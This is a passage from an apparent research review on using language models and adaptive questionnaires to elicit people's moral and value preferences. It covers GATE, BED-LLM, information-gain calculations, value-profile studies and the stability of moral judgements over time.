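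All these effects are weaker than those in earlier studies that used handwritten dilemmas, and the researchers think the stories may be the reason. The omission stories add a second person, which changes more than whether the main character acts. Readers may also assume that if Noor turned down the renovation, another architect would take it on, so the harm that was meant to be avoidable would happen anyway. A trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley towards fewer people, rules this out because nobody else can act. The extra detail in realistic stories gives readers more room to assume facts that the designer never intended.

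### Asking questions live

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new questions for each person during the conversation, instead of drawing everyone's questions from the same fixed set, as a template does. They call this method generative active task elicitation (GATE).

In the moral task, GPT-4 had to find out in what circumstances, if any, the participant thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable. Before each question, GPT-4 received a description of this goal, everything the participant had said so far, and an instruction to ask the most informative next question. The question had to cover something earlier questions had missed, in language a non-expert would understand. Unlike some adaptive questionnaires, GPT-4 tried to follow this instruction without calculating how informative a question would be.

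The researchers compared three types of question.

- **Edge cases** describe a specific situation for the participant to judge. In the example that the researchers gave GPT-4, the thief is starving and the bread would otherwise go to waste.
- **Yes-or-no questions** can be more general, such as whether it matters that the baker is rich. They are easy to answer and can cover many situations at once.
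- **Open questions** invite an explanation, such as what would make a theft excusable and why. They can bring out considerations that nobody thought to ask about, but they take more effort to answer and can be too broad.

Participants could reply at any length to all three types. Instead of answering questions, a fourth group wrote a short paragraph explaining when they thought stealing bread was acceptable. This comparison matters because a questionnaire is hardly worth building if people can explain their views just as well without one.

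Each session lasted up to five minutes. Participants then judged new bread-stealing situations that the researchers had written, while GPT-4 used the transcript or paragraph to estimate the probability that the participant would say yes to each. The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave a 50% chance of "yes" before the conversation and 80% afterwards, the score rose by 0.3 for a participant who said yes and fell by 0.3 for one who said no, since the probability of "no" had dropped from 50% to 20%. The researchers also measured the gain minute by minute, to reward methods that improved the predictions quickly.

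The full study had 388 participants and three tasks. The other two tasks were predicting which articles people would like to read and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. The bread task had 121 participants, about 30 for each method. All three types of question helped GPT-4 predict participants' judgements better than it could with no information about them. Yes-or-no questions did better on average than the self-written paragraphs, but this advantage was not statistically significant in the bread task. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, so this result does not show that the methods are equally good.

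Participants generally found GATE less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This can matter because people who try to write down a rule often leave out cases they would readily accept if shown them. One participant in the email task, for example, wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A question that raises a new consideration might also change the person's view, but Li and colleagues saw no such shift when they compared the later judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written paragraphs.

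### Training a model to ask better questions

OffTheRails and GATE both used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind today's models. A current model might well keep means and side effects apart. But GATE also left open whether to train a model specifically to ask good questions instead of just instructing it to, and a more capable model does not automatically settle that question.

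In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model to ask questions about people's taste in films. They began with complete written profiles of people's tastes. A large model sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produced a training example that paired the remaining profile with the question that would recover the missing fact. A smaller model learned from these examples to ask the next question when given an incomplete profile.

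The trained model asked first about genre and period, then about directors and visual style, and finally about details such as special effects. To test it, the researchers had it ask a simulated user up to ten questions and compared the resulting profile with the real one. The ROUGE score, which measures how much two texts overlap, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 afterwards.

It is unclear whether this would work as well for ethics. The method needs complete profiles, and a person's moral views may not be complete before someone asks about them. The simulated users are another weakness. Li and colleagues also ran GATE on simulated people, telling GPT-4, for example, to answer as a follower of Kant's ethics. The methods that worked best on simulated people generally also worked best on real ones in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the task about stealing bread.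 A model that learned to question simulated people about ethics might therefore be poor at questioning real ones.

There is also no agreed standard for which questions about someone's views are worth asking. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. If the two possible answers to each question are equally likely, both questions remove the same amount of uncertainty, but only the first is of much use to the recruiter. In an automated interview, the model has to judge what is worth knowing.

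To find out whether models agree about this, De Lima and Yang gave 11 of them the same 142 arguments about controversial topics. Each model judged whether each argument was worth pursuing under each of 71 topics, a total of 10,082 judgements per model. Most correlations between two models were between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument was that a multi-party system could make majorities rarer and policies harder to pass. Every model thought it worth pursuing when the topic was multi-party systems. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, three models were at least 97% in favour of pursuing it, while the three versions of Alibaba's Qwen were at or near zero.

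These models were much smaller than the leading ones, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they judged arguments without writing any questions. Even so, their disagreement is large enough to matter, because two teams could give the same instructions to different models and end up asking the same respondent about quite different things. Anyone can see what a designer left out of a list of features by reading it, but when a model writes the questions, researchers can only find what it leaves out by comparing many conversations.

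### Interviewing 80,000 people

Anthropic has built an AI interviewer with human review of some of those choices. According to Anthropic, its Claude model drafts an interview guide from the researchers' goals, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews participants in their own languages, asking follow-up questions based on their answers. Afterwards, it sorts the responses into themes and picks out quotations, which the researchers check.

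Anthropic first interviewed 1,250 professionals as a test, then in December 2025 invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* finds that plausible, and gives the previous benchmark as an archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide.

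The interviews covered people's hopes and fears for AI, not how to weigh one person's claims against another's, but they show what follow-up questions can add. One set question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many participants started with productivity at work. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some turned out to want something else. For example, people who wanted to automate their email really wanted more time with their families.

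This affected the totals, because Claude assigned each participant to one main category. Someone who wanted help with email might have counted towards "professional excellence" (18.8% of participants) after the first answer and towards "time freedom" (11.1%) after the second. A written survey with a single answer box would have recorded only the first answer.

It is harder to say which answer better represents what the person wants. The follow-up question implies a deeper hope behind the practical one, and participants may have felt they ought to supply it. The follow-ups also varied from person to person, so participants in the same category had not all answered the same questions. Researchers approved the guide, but nobody could approve the follow-ups in 80,508 interviews before Claude asked them.

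### Building a profile without asking about values

Some researchers have tried leaving out questions about values. In Yun, Su and Wang (2026), *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude. Its instructions told it to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about things like work, food and video games.

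Participants also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three items each. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire as that person. Its ratings matched the participant's ratings 30.1% of the time and were within one point, on a six-point scale, 63.6% of the time. That is better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58.

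Many of the errors occurred because the model tended to give low ratings to values that a person had not talked about. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Another rated the natural environment 6, and the model rated it 2. A questionnaire avoids this mistake because everyone answers questions about every value, whereas casual conversation mostly covers whatever is on a person's mind.

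The model also did well in some cases where a keyword search would have found nothing. It used a third participant's liking for strategy games, his reading about the dangers of AI and his plans for law school to give him a 5 for national security, the same score he had given himself.

Participants then saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the survey items. Another thought that Korean respondents like herself tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that the model's answers for her were less cautious. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the participants' own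 answers.

In another test, a language model answered questions as if it were the participant, using either the chats or the questionnaire scores. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. For questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them, the chat version averaged 4.83 and the questionnaire version 4.62. On the responsibilities of the wealthy, the questionnaire version scored slightly higher, at 4.85 to 4.80. The ratings reflect both agreement and tone, and the chat version had an advantage in tone because it could draw on the participant's own writing. The closeness of the ratings is striking because participants spent an average of 3.3 hours chatting and only about 20 minutes on the survey.

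All 20 participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups, but the errors of silence would probably occur in any group. Asking is safer for a designer who needs to know where someone stands on a particular value. Chats are more useful for details that no survey would include, but people may not realise what they are revealing, which raises a problem of consent that surveys do not. Seventeen participants worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

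### Checking what the model wrote

A generated question can be unclear, implausible or about the wrong thing, whichever method produced it. Researchers who fix their questions in advance can test them before relying on the answers, as Fränken and colleagues did for the severity of the harms they described.

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) describe such checks in more detail in *ValueFlow*. They needed questions to measure the values that AI agents express as they influence one another, but a questionnaire for people could use the same procedure. They started with short descriptions of 56 values from an older survey by Schwartz. For each value, language models wrote seven questions to which "yes" expresses support and three to which "yes" expresses rejection, for a total of 560. For example, answering "yes" to "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" expresses support for equality.

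A second language model then judged whether a "yes" to each question expressed support or rejection, as intended. An optimisation program adjusted the instructions and examples given to the question writers until as many questions as possible passed. This check costs little enough to run on every question, but if both models misread a value in the same way, the bad question passes, and the optimisation may even encourage more like it.

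For that reason, human judgement is still needed. Liu and colleagues randomly selected three questions for each value, 168 in total. Three people read each question with a description of the value and judged whether answering "yes" meant supporting or rejecting it, regardless of their own view of the value. The majority agreed with the intended direction in 86.73% of cases.

The remaining 13% would distort the results. In this scheme, "yes" to a positive question scores 10 and "no" scores 0, the scores are reversed for negative questions, and a value's score is the average of its ten questions. If 13% of the questions are scored in the wrong direction, respondents will look more moderate than they are: one who fully supports a value will score about 8.7 on average instead of 10, and one who fully rejects it will score 1.3 instead of 0. The errors may also be concentrated in a few values,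 whose scores would then be much less accurate than the rest.

One of the four sample questions the researchers print seems to contain this kind of error. "Do you feel the need to control others?" counts as a negative question for social power, so answering "yes" lowers the score. But someone who wants to control others presumably values social power.

Mixing positive and negative questions helps guard against some people's tendency to say yes regardless of the question. With seven positive and three negative questions, a person who said yes to everything would score 7 on all 56 values and appear to mildly support them all, including values that conflict. An even split would give the same person a neutral score of 5, though negative questions can be awkward to write and easy to misread.

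Agreement about direction is also a fairly weak test, because a question can point the right way and still measure something else. For example, "Do you feel excited when discovering something new?" clearly leans towards curiosity, but almost anyone would say yes, so it does little to separate people who care about curiosity from people who don't. Designers can find such questions by trying them on a sample of respondents. In GATE, Li and colleagues checked their test situations this way and found that opinion was closely divided on many and nearly unanimous on many others.

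Live questions are the hardest to check, because each one may be new and the respondent sees it within seconds. Researchers can read a sample of transcripts afterwards or test, as GATE did, whether the answers predict the person's judgement of new cases. A good prediction score suggests that the conversation worked as a whole, but it would not reveal an individual leading question. A second model could also screen each question before the respondent sees it, and would at least catch obvious failures, such as asking two questions at once.

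## How does an adaptive questionnaire choose the next question?

In GATE, GPT-4 followed an instruction to ask informative questions. A program can instead calculate how informative each question is likely to be and ask the one with the highest estimate, repeating this after each answer. Computer scientists call this active learning, because the program chooses which data to collect.

1. Give a probability to each set of preferences that the respondent might have.
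2. Score candidate questions by how much their answers are likely to narrow down these possibilities.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the probabilities in light of the answer, and go back to step 2.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. The program multiplies the probability of each possible set of preferences by the chance that someone with those preferences would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A single answer usually shifts these probabilities without ruling anything out.

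### How much is a question worth?

The usual score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer is likely to bring. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The formula is

expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the preferences).

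The first term measures the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the respondent's preferences were known exactly, since people waver and make mistakes. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the preferences.

Suppose a respondent is equally likely to favour life-years or dependents. The program could ask about Patient A, who would gain more years, and Patient B, who has more dependents. Someone who favours life-years picks A 90% of the time, and someone who favours dependents picks B 90% of the time. Overall, A and B are equally likely answers, so the first term is 1 bit. If the program knew which type of respondent it was dealing with, the split would be 90 to 10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The question therefore gains about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the respondent picks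 A, Bayes' rule gives

P(favours life-years) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The program's probabilities have moved from 50/50 to 90/10. A second question of the same kind would gain only 0.21 bits, because the answer is now mostly predictable. The 90% probability would rise to about 99% if the respondent again chose the patient with more years to gain, and fall back to 50% if she chose the other patient.

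Now suppose that Patient A would gain more years and also has more dependents. Both types of respondent pick A 90% of the time, so both terms are 0.47 bits and the information gain is zero. The gain is also zero for a question about two patients who differ only in eye colour. The answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and knowing the respondent's preferences would not make it more predictable. A program that always chose the question with the least predictable answer could therefore choose this uninformative one.

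Real questionnaires have to allow for far more than two types of respondent. If the program uses a utility function, each type is a set of weights, and the logistic rule gives the probability of each answer. There are infinitely many sets of weights, so the program usually works with a sample. It may also have to score only a sample of the millions of possible pairs. Another shortcut is that the rule is greedy, as Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) point out in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. It considers only the next answer and does not plan several questions ahead.

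### Information about what?

A program that tries to learn every weight precisely may ask about details that never affect a decision. If the weight of work hours is uncertain but too small to change who gets a kidney, there is little reason to ask more about it. *GUIDE* (2026) therefore scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the respondent's ranking of the options. It uses a language model to help write the questions and compares different types of question on the same scale. It also stores some preferences, such as tie-breakers, as rules instead of weights.

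*VISTA* (2026) asks the survey questions that would best predict a person's answers to a target set of other questions. It stops when the predictive value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best first question's value, so some people answer fewer questions than others. This saves effort, but the designer has to choose the target questions in advance, and the questionnaire may reveal little about decisions that nobody foresaw.

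### Calculating with a language model

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to hypotheses written in ordinary language. A language model first writes a varied set of hypotheses about the respondent. In a moral questionnaire, one might be "She puts whoever has waited longest first, except when the other patient has young children." The model checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer, and the program discards any that make one of those answers too unlikely. The rest get equal probability. The model then writes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. From these probabilities, the program uses the formula to score each question and asks the best one.

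The researchers tested this on 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Each category had 100 targets, and a language model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found the target with different ways of choosing questions.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
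| GPT-4o simply writes the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest information gain, with hypotheses not checked against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Checked hypotheses, but GPT-4o judges which question is most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Checked hypotheses, least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Checked hypotheses, highest information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

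BED-LLM did better than letting GPT-4o choose the questions itself, so the calculation helped, but only when the hypotheses were good. Without the check against earlier answers, BED-LLM did worse than simple prompting on animals and things. Leaving out the second term of the formula also lowered its success rate on celebrities by 22 points. Across six models and all three categories, BED-LLM's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than that of prompting alone.

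A second test involved film preferences, which are less clear-cut than the identity of a hidden celebrity. The program asked each of 200 simulated users five questions and then recommended ten films. The model playing the user rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those from prompting alone, although prompting did relatively better here than in the celebrity game. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the user were different models.

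No people answered questions in either test, and a current model might need less help than GPT-4o did. The check on earlier answers could also cause problems with moral questions. In the example with Patients A and B, one out-of-character answer leaves the true possibility with a 10% probability, and later answers can raise that probability again. A strict filter would permanently discard the true possibility. Choudhury and colleagues can loosen the filter by lowering its threshold, but this also keeps more wrong hypotheses.

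BED-LLM also has to query the language model many times before each question. Li, Chang and Garcia avoided this by training a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate a conventional program that calculates information gain. In one task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 others. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite and 1 the least favourite, the recommended film's average position improved from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.10. Models trained on the program's calculated questions consistently did better than models trained on random ones. The skill did not carry over to a type of task missing from the training, though, so a model trained this way on films might be bad at choosing questions about kidney allocation. The simulated users also chose films by adding up weighted features, which many people do not do when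 they make moral decisions.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for a shopping assistant. A language model suggested questions, and a program calculated which one would best narrow down a fixed list of products. This method was more likely to find the right product than prompting alone, but the researchers describe it as a proof of concept.

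### Choosing ethical tests for machines

Adaptive selection can also help people decide whether a machine behaves acceptably. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of test scenarios for an autonomous system, simulates them, and asks which outcome is preferable. In one case study, each scenario uses 40 numbers to specify where to install small power units on an electricity grid and how much reactive power (which helps to control voltage) each unit may supply. The judge sees only four results: how even the voltage is, the cost, how well the grid serves neglected areas, and how well it withstands problems.

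SEED-SET uses one statistical model to predict these results from the scenario and another to predict the judgement from the results. It scores each pair of scenarios by adding the expected information about the results, the expected information about the judge's preferences, and how much the judge is likely to favour the scenarios. The last term steers the tests towards cases that matter to the judge. But it also means that the scenarios are not chosen only to learn the judge's preferences, and SEED-SET may learn little about scenarios the judge dislikes.

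On the larger of two simulated grids, SEED-SET found scenarios that fitted the judge's criteria better than those found by random testing or by methods that predicted judgements directly from the 40 numbers. It also did better in a simulation of a firefighting drone, where the preferred scenarios were the more damaging ones because the aim was to find hard tests.

In these case studies the judge was GPT-4o, following written criteria. On the power grid, it had to choose the scenario that served neglected areas better, or the cheaper one if the two were within 0.5 of each other on service. Parashar and colleagues mainly measured success as service to neglected areas minus half the cost. This only approximates the tie-breaker, so they also ranked scenarios from GPT-4o's own comparisons and found roughly the same trends.

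The experiments show that SEED-SET can find scenarios that fit a rule someone has already written down. A questionnaire is most useful when people cannot write down their rule, but that case is much harder to test without human respondents. Parashar and colleagues assume that respondents are honest, that their preferences stay the same, and that the designers have listed every result that matters.

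### When people skip hard questions

Expected information gain assumes that the respondent will answer. But the most informative questions can also be the most tiring, and people may skip them. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) addresses this problem in surveys that estimate the preferences of a whole population.

They describe these preferences by the share of people who would choose each option from the full list. Suppose the question is what should matter most in kidney allocation, and that 30% would choose waiting time and 10% would choose dependents from a list of seven options. If the survey offers only these two, the model predicts that 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% will choose waiting time. The program can therefore learn about the full list by asking about a few options at a time. To choose which options to offer,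 it uses

effective information gain = chance of a reply × expected information gain.

For example, a question with seven options might provide 1 bit of information if people answer it, but only 40% of them do. A question with two options might provide 0.5 bits and get an answer from 90%. Multiplying the information by the chance of an answer gives 0.4 bits for the first question and 0.45 for the second, so the program asks the second. It estimates the chance of an answer from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options.

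Fukuda and Inoue simulated a survey with seven options, which allow 120 different questions, and had the program ask 100 questions in a row. The table shows how far the final estimates were from the true shares.

| How the program chose questions | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Expected information gain | 0.0152 |
| Effective information gain, all questions scored | 0.0119 |
| Effective information gain, up to 80 questions scored | 0.0117 |

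Choosing questions by ordinary information gain did about 16% worse than choosing them at random, presumably because it kept picking questions that the simulated people skipped. Allowing for skipped questions made the error about 10% smaller than with random questions. Fukuda and Inoue give no margins of error for these figures, so a difference of this size could partly be chance.

Their program learns nothing about preferences from a skipped question. This is reasonable if people skip long lists because they are tired, but they may have other reasons for skipping a moral question. Someone who refuses to choose between a child and a pensioner may think that age should not count. If many people skip the question for that reason, the answers will come mainly from people who think it should, and the survey will overstate support for using age.

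### What if the assumptions are wrong?

A 2024 paper by Keswani and colleagues tested three assumptions behind active learning: that preferences are stable, that the program uses the right kind of model, and that answers contain little noise. They had reason to doubt all three. For example, many participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues weighted patients' features differently from one session to the next.

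Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who compared up to 50 pairs of patients. Most scored each patient by a weighted sum of features. The researchers compared random questions with two active methods. A Bayesian method chose questions by expected information gain, while version-space learning selected the pair for which the current model's prediction was least certain. After each simulated questionnaire, they measured how well the fitted model predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

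When the assumptions about stability held, both active methods predicted choices better than random questions did. The table shows how the Bayesian method, generally the more robust of the two, performed when the researchers broke each assumption.

| Simulated respondent | Better than random questions | No better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Changes preferences partway through | With 5 features, especially after an early change | With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
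| Uses if-then rules | Slightly, with many features and over 30 questions | With few features |
| Weighs one feature differently depending on another | When few features interact | When many do |
| Uses features the questionnaire leaves out | When few are missing | When many are missing |
| Wavers when two patients score about the same | Even with a lot of noise | No such case reported |
| Has slightly different weights at every question | Only when the differences are very small | In almost all cases |

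A late change in preferences does so much damage because the program chooses questions based on the preferences it has already found. Suppose the first 20 answers suggest that a respondent doesn't care about waiting time. The program then asks little about it. If she starts to care, she gets few chances to show it, and the program still counts her 20 old answers as evidence that she doesn't. Random questions keep covering every feature. The active methods would catch up eventually, but designers usually use them because they can't ask many questions.

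The program can also choose poor questions if it assumes the wrong model of how people decide. If it only considers weighted sums, it picks the question that best separates one weighted sum from another. It won't look for a question that reveals an if-then rule, because it doesn't consider such rules possible. More answers can then increase its confidence in weights that don't describe how the person decides. Keswani and colleagues also cite evidence that data from active learning is tied to the model used to select it, so the old answers may be less useful if designers later switch to a better model.

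The two kinds of noise had very different effects. People who waver over close choices still have fixed weights, and the second term of the formula already allows for some unpredictability in their answers. But if the weights change from question to question, there is no single set to find, and choosing questions carefully hardly helps.

Designers can reduce some of these risks by giving recent answers more weight or letting the model include combinations of features. But Keswani and colleagues point out that most such remedies require knowing in advance which assumption is likely to fail. Designers can also choose some questions at random and use the answers only to test the model. If the model predicts these answers much worse than the ones it learned from, something is wrong. Testing this way leaves fewer questions for learning the preferences.

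These results come from simulated respondents whose preferences were much simpler than most people's. They show how active learning can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

### A test with people

Johnston and colleagues tested adaptive questions on 193 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020, when there were not enough critical care beds for everyone with COVID-19, and compared policies for deciding who should get a bed. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with British data, and participants saw the likely results of each: life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

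The method uses robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case. Many sets of weights are still possible after any set of answers, so the program recommends the policy that would do best under the least favourable of them. It chooses each question so that even the least helpful answer will leave it with as good a recommendation as possible. Like BED-LLM, it adapts to every answer, but it aims for a safe recommendation instead of the greatest expected information gain.

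Each participant answered ten questions chosen this way and ten random ones. Half got the adaptive questions first, and everyone solved three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants said which of the two they preferred, without being told which set of questions had produced each one.

About 20% of participants had no preference, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the 155 with a preference, 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues call this a 21% advantage, meaning the gap between the two shares in percentage points. The result is unlikely to be chance, and it is better evidence than a simulation because participants judged the policies themselves. Still, about two in five of those with a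 preference got a better policy from the random questions.

The program used the same worst-case rule to make both recommendations. That made the comparison of questions fair, but random questions might have done better with a different rule. The experiment also gave preferences little time to change. Participants averaged six and a half minutes on the whole questionnaire, and the adaptive part ended after ten questions. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, the worst failures came when preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions.

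## Do people give the same answers twice, and do they act on them?

Fitting a utility function to someone's answers makes sense only if the answers reflect something that lasts beyond the session. Researchers have checked this by asking the same person the same question on another day, giving them a different kind of questionnaire, and comparing what people say with what they do when the choice is real. Someone can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a woman might say every week that she would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain, but keep the money when the choice is real.

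### The same question on another day

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients in every session of their kidney survey to measure how often people change their answers. Between showings, the software swapped the two patients' positions and reordered their features, which made the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and spread the ten sessions over two weeks. Many dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

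For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often participants gave their own more common answer. On easy pairs, such as one in which Patient A would gain 20 years of life and Patient B only 5, they did so about 99% of the time. Participants were less consistent on pairs that divided them. In one such pair, Patient A would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time and gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Consistency was 86% and 88% on the other two divisive pairs in the second study, and 90% on the only one in the first. On average, then, people departed from their usual answer on divisive pairs 10 to 14% of the time, which is in the lower half of the 10 to 18% range in the paper's abstract.

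Participants varied widely in how consistently they answered. On one divisive pair, 20 participants never changed their answer, while nine gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs. The measure also slightly overstates consistency, because the "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often. A participant who tossed a coin all twenty times a pair was shown would score about 59% on average, rather than 50%.

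The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair. In the second study, a person's two models agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Models fitted to only 60 answers would disagree somewhat even if the person never wavered, so the researchers ran the same test on a simulated respondent who always followed one strict rule, and the models agreed on 88.6% of pairs. They take the nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. A simpler explanation is also possible, because a respondent with fixed weights who wavers over close pairs would also score below 88.6%.

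Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only six points less than two models of the same person. By this measure, people differ from themselves almost as much as from each other, but the gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data. The models of different people used all their sessions, so they had several times as much data and less fitting error than the models of the same person.

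Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features per patient. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured the same patient, and in the hardest, four favoured each patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions. These 404 people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were probably more conscientious than those who left, so the rate in the general public may be higher.

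Models of the same person also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). When the researchers predicted answers they had held back, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since inconsistent answers are harder to predict. But for the unstable group, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse the longer it was in use, in three of four tests.

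Other moral questions give similar results. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five people, for instance by diverting poisonous gas from one room into another. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters renamed. Half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share that crossed was lowest (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs and highest (20%) for the gas leak. Psychologists who use a single dilemma of this kind to classify people as utilitarian would classify about one in seven differently a week later. Answers to general statements do not seem any more stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of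 Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to items from two questionnaires about moral values were about as stable as answers to these dilemmas.

### The ceiling on prediction

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose someone chooses Patient A in a certain pair 86% of the time. If a program predicts A in a share q of cases and B in the rest, it will be right with probability

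0.86q + 0.14(1 − q) = 0.14 + 0.72q.

This is highest when q = 1, so the program does best by always predicting A, which is right 86% of the time. More data or a larger model cannot raise that figure. A developer whose model already gets 85% of such choices right would gain almost nothing by adding features to explain the other 15%.

A survey that asks this person only once does worse. A system that stored her first answer would correctly predict her next one only about three times in four, because two separate answers from her match with probability 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

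The ceiling is higher for a mixture of easy and hard pairs. Across all six repeated pairs in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their usual answer 93% of the time. A program could exceed the ceiling if a person's answers changed in a pattern. If someone chose A for five sessions and B for the next five, a fixed prediction would be right half the time, but a program that detected the switch could do much better.

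### Two questionnaires, one group of people

A person can answer one questionnaire consistently and still express different values on another. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave 55 Americans the 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, followed by 120 questions about everyday dilemmas, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. The dilemmas came from people seeking advice on Reddit. Two language models wrote the possible actions, and each question offered four, each meant to express a different one of Schwartz's ten values. In one dilemma, a separated mother learns that her son's father is taking the boy to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house, although the parents had agreed to talk before introducing him to a new partner. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting, concentrate on the boy's enjoyment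 or appeal to family traditions.

The researchers scored each value by how often participants chose actions that expressed it. These scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with scores from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Although Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, both parts of the study asked people about themselves or about imaginary situations, so it compares two ways of measuring values and doesn't show whether people act on them.

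The correlation of 0.41 is also weak evidence about whether individual participants contradicted themselves, because it seems to compare the group's average profile on one instrument with its average profile on the other. Each profile has only ten values, and if these are treated as a sample, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

The two instruments can reasonably give different results, because choosing an action means judging both what it stands for and whether it would work. Someone can care deeply about tradition and still think a lecture on family traditions is a poor way to settle an argument with an ex-partner. The language models' choices in the study support this explanation. Their average choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average, which would make sense if some of the actions were simply better advice.

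Participants saw five of the dilemmas twice in the same sitting, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Choosing at random among four options would produce the same answer 25% of the time. These inconsistencies mostly cancel out in an average over 47 people and more than a hundred dilemmas, so they are unlikely to explain the low correlation, but they would matter much more for a profile of one person.

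In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that which of two actions people judged more moral could depend on how they were asked. So if a system will have to choose between patients, its designer is safer asking people to make that choice than inferring it from how they rate values.

### Imagined choices and real ones

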